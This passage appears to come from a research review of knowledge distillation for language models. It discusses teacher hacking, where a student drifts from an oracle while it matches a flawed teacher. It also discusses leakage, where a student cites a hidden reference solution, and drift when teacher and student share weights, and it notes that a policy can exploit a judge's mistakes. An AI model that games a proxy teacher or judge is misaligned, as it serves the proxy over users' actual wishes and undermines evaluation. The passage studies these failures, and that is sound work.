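Their design resembles the gold reward model of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. An oracle model with 3 billion parameters stands in for the ground truth. A smaller teacher learns from the oracle's answers, and a student, often smaller still, learns from the teacher. When a student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries of news articles, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. Using fewer prompts with more responses to each made the rise worse.

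The rise did not occur when the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training. Even training on a fixed set of responses did no harm in the first one to three epochs. This is reassuring for EL, whose student writes new responses in every epoch and trains for only three epochs.

But Cui's failed student also wrote its own responses. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that Tiapkin's teacher and student had both learned from the oracle first, so the student's text resembled the teacher's training data. The fine-tuned student in Cui's experiments avoided loops, which supports this explanation.

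The two kinds of teacher also make different errors. Tiapkin's teachers are imperfect copies of the oracle, while a biased coach pushes every prediction in the same direction. In the earlier example, if readers want two paragraphs, the student moves away from what they want as it learns to match its four-paragraph teacher. This fits Tiapkin and colleagues' definition of teacher hacking, and fresh responses would not prevent it.

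### Traces of the hidden context

A student model can also learn to refer to material that only its teacher was given. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text. The teacher was the same model, given a reference solution. The trained model began to cite a solution that was not in its prompt. In one answer about a sample mean, it wrote that the reference solution was "No" and contradicted its own calculation. Such references became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

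The researchers call this information leakage and trace it to the imitation gap. As with conflicting advice, part of the loss remains however long the student trains. The student can do no better than match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that the teacher's prompt might contain. They prove that the remaining loss is the mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's next-token prediction depends on which solution it reads. Suppose two solutions are equally likely, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after reading one and 0.1 after reading the other. The student's best choice is 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.37.

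Each update still pulls the student towards whichever solution the teacher was just given. These pulls cancel out on average, but Yang, Qin and colleagues argue that they affect the model over many updates, and that it learns to guess at the hidden solution from the problem. Consistent with this, the gap between student and teacher soon stopped shrinking, whereas it kept shrinking when a separate teacher was given only the same input as the student.

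The theorem probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A teacher may mention its reference solution whatever that solution is, so the habit is part of its average behavior across solutions, and the student can learn it by ordinary imitation. EL's advice contains no solution for the student to guess, which should limit leakage that comes from guessing. It could still teach a student to refer to guidance that no user has given, much as the reasoning models in the RGSD experiments referred to their rubrics.

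Leakage can reinforce itself when the teacher and student share weights. In these experiments, the teacher always had the student's current weights, so once the student cited a reference solution more often, the teacher was likely to do so too, which made the habit part of the next target. *One Symptom, Three Levers* likewise warns that self-distillation can drift because the teacher is the model itself. EL's default teacher is frozen, so it cannot pick up the student's new habits, but a teacher updated each epoch can.

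Yang, Qin and colleagues propose using the correctness of the answer to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to determine by how much. Their method improved on the untrained model by an average of 4.69 per cent across five tests of reasoning about images and text, and it kept improving after ordinary self-distillation had begun to decline. An essay has no correct answer, so a judge would have to set the direction of each change, and the policy could again exploit the judge's mistakes.
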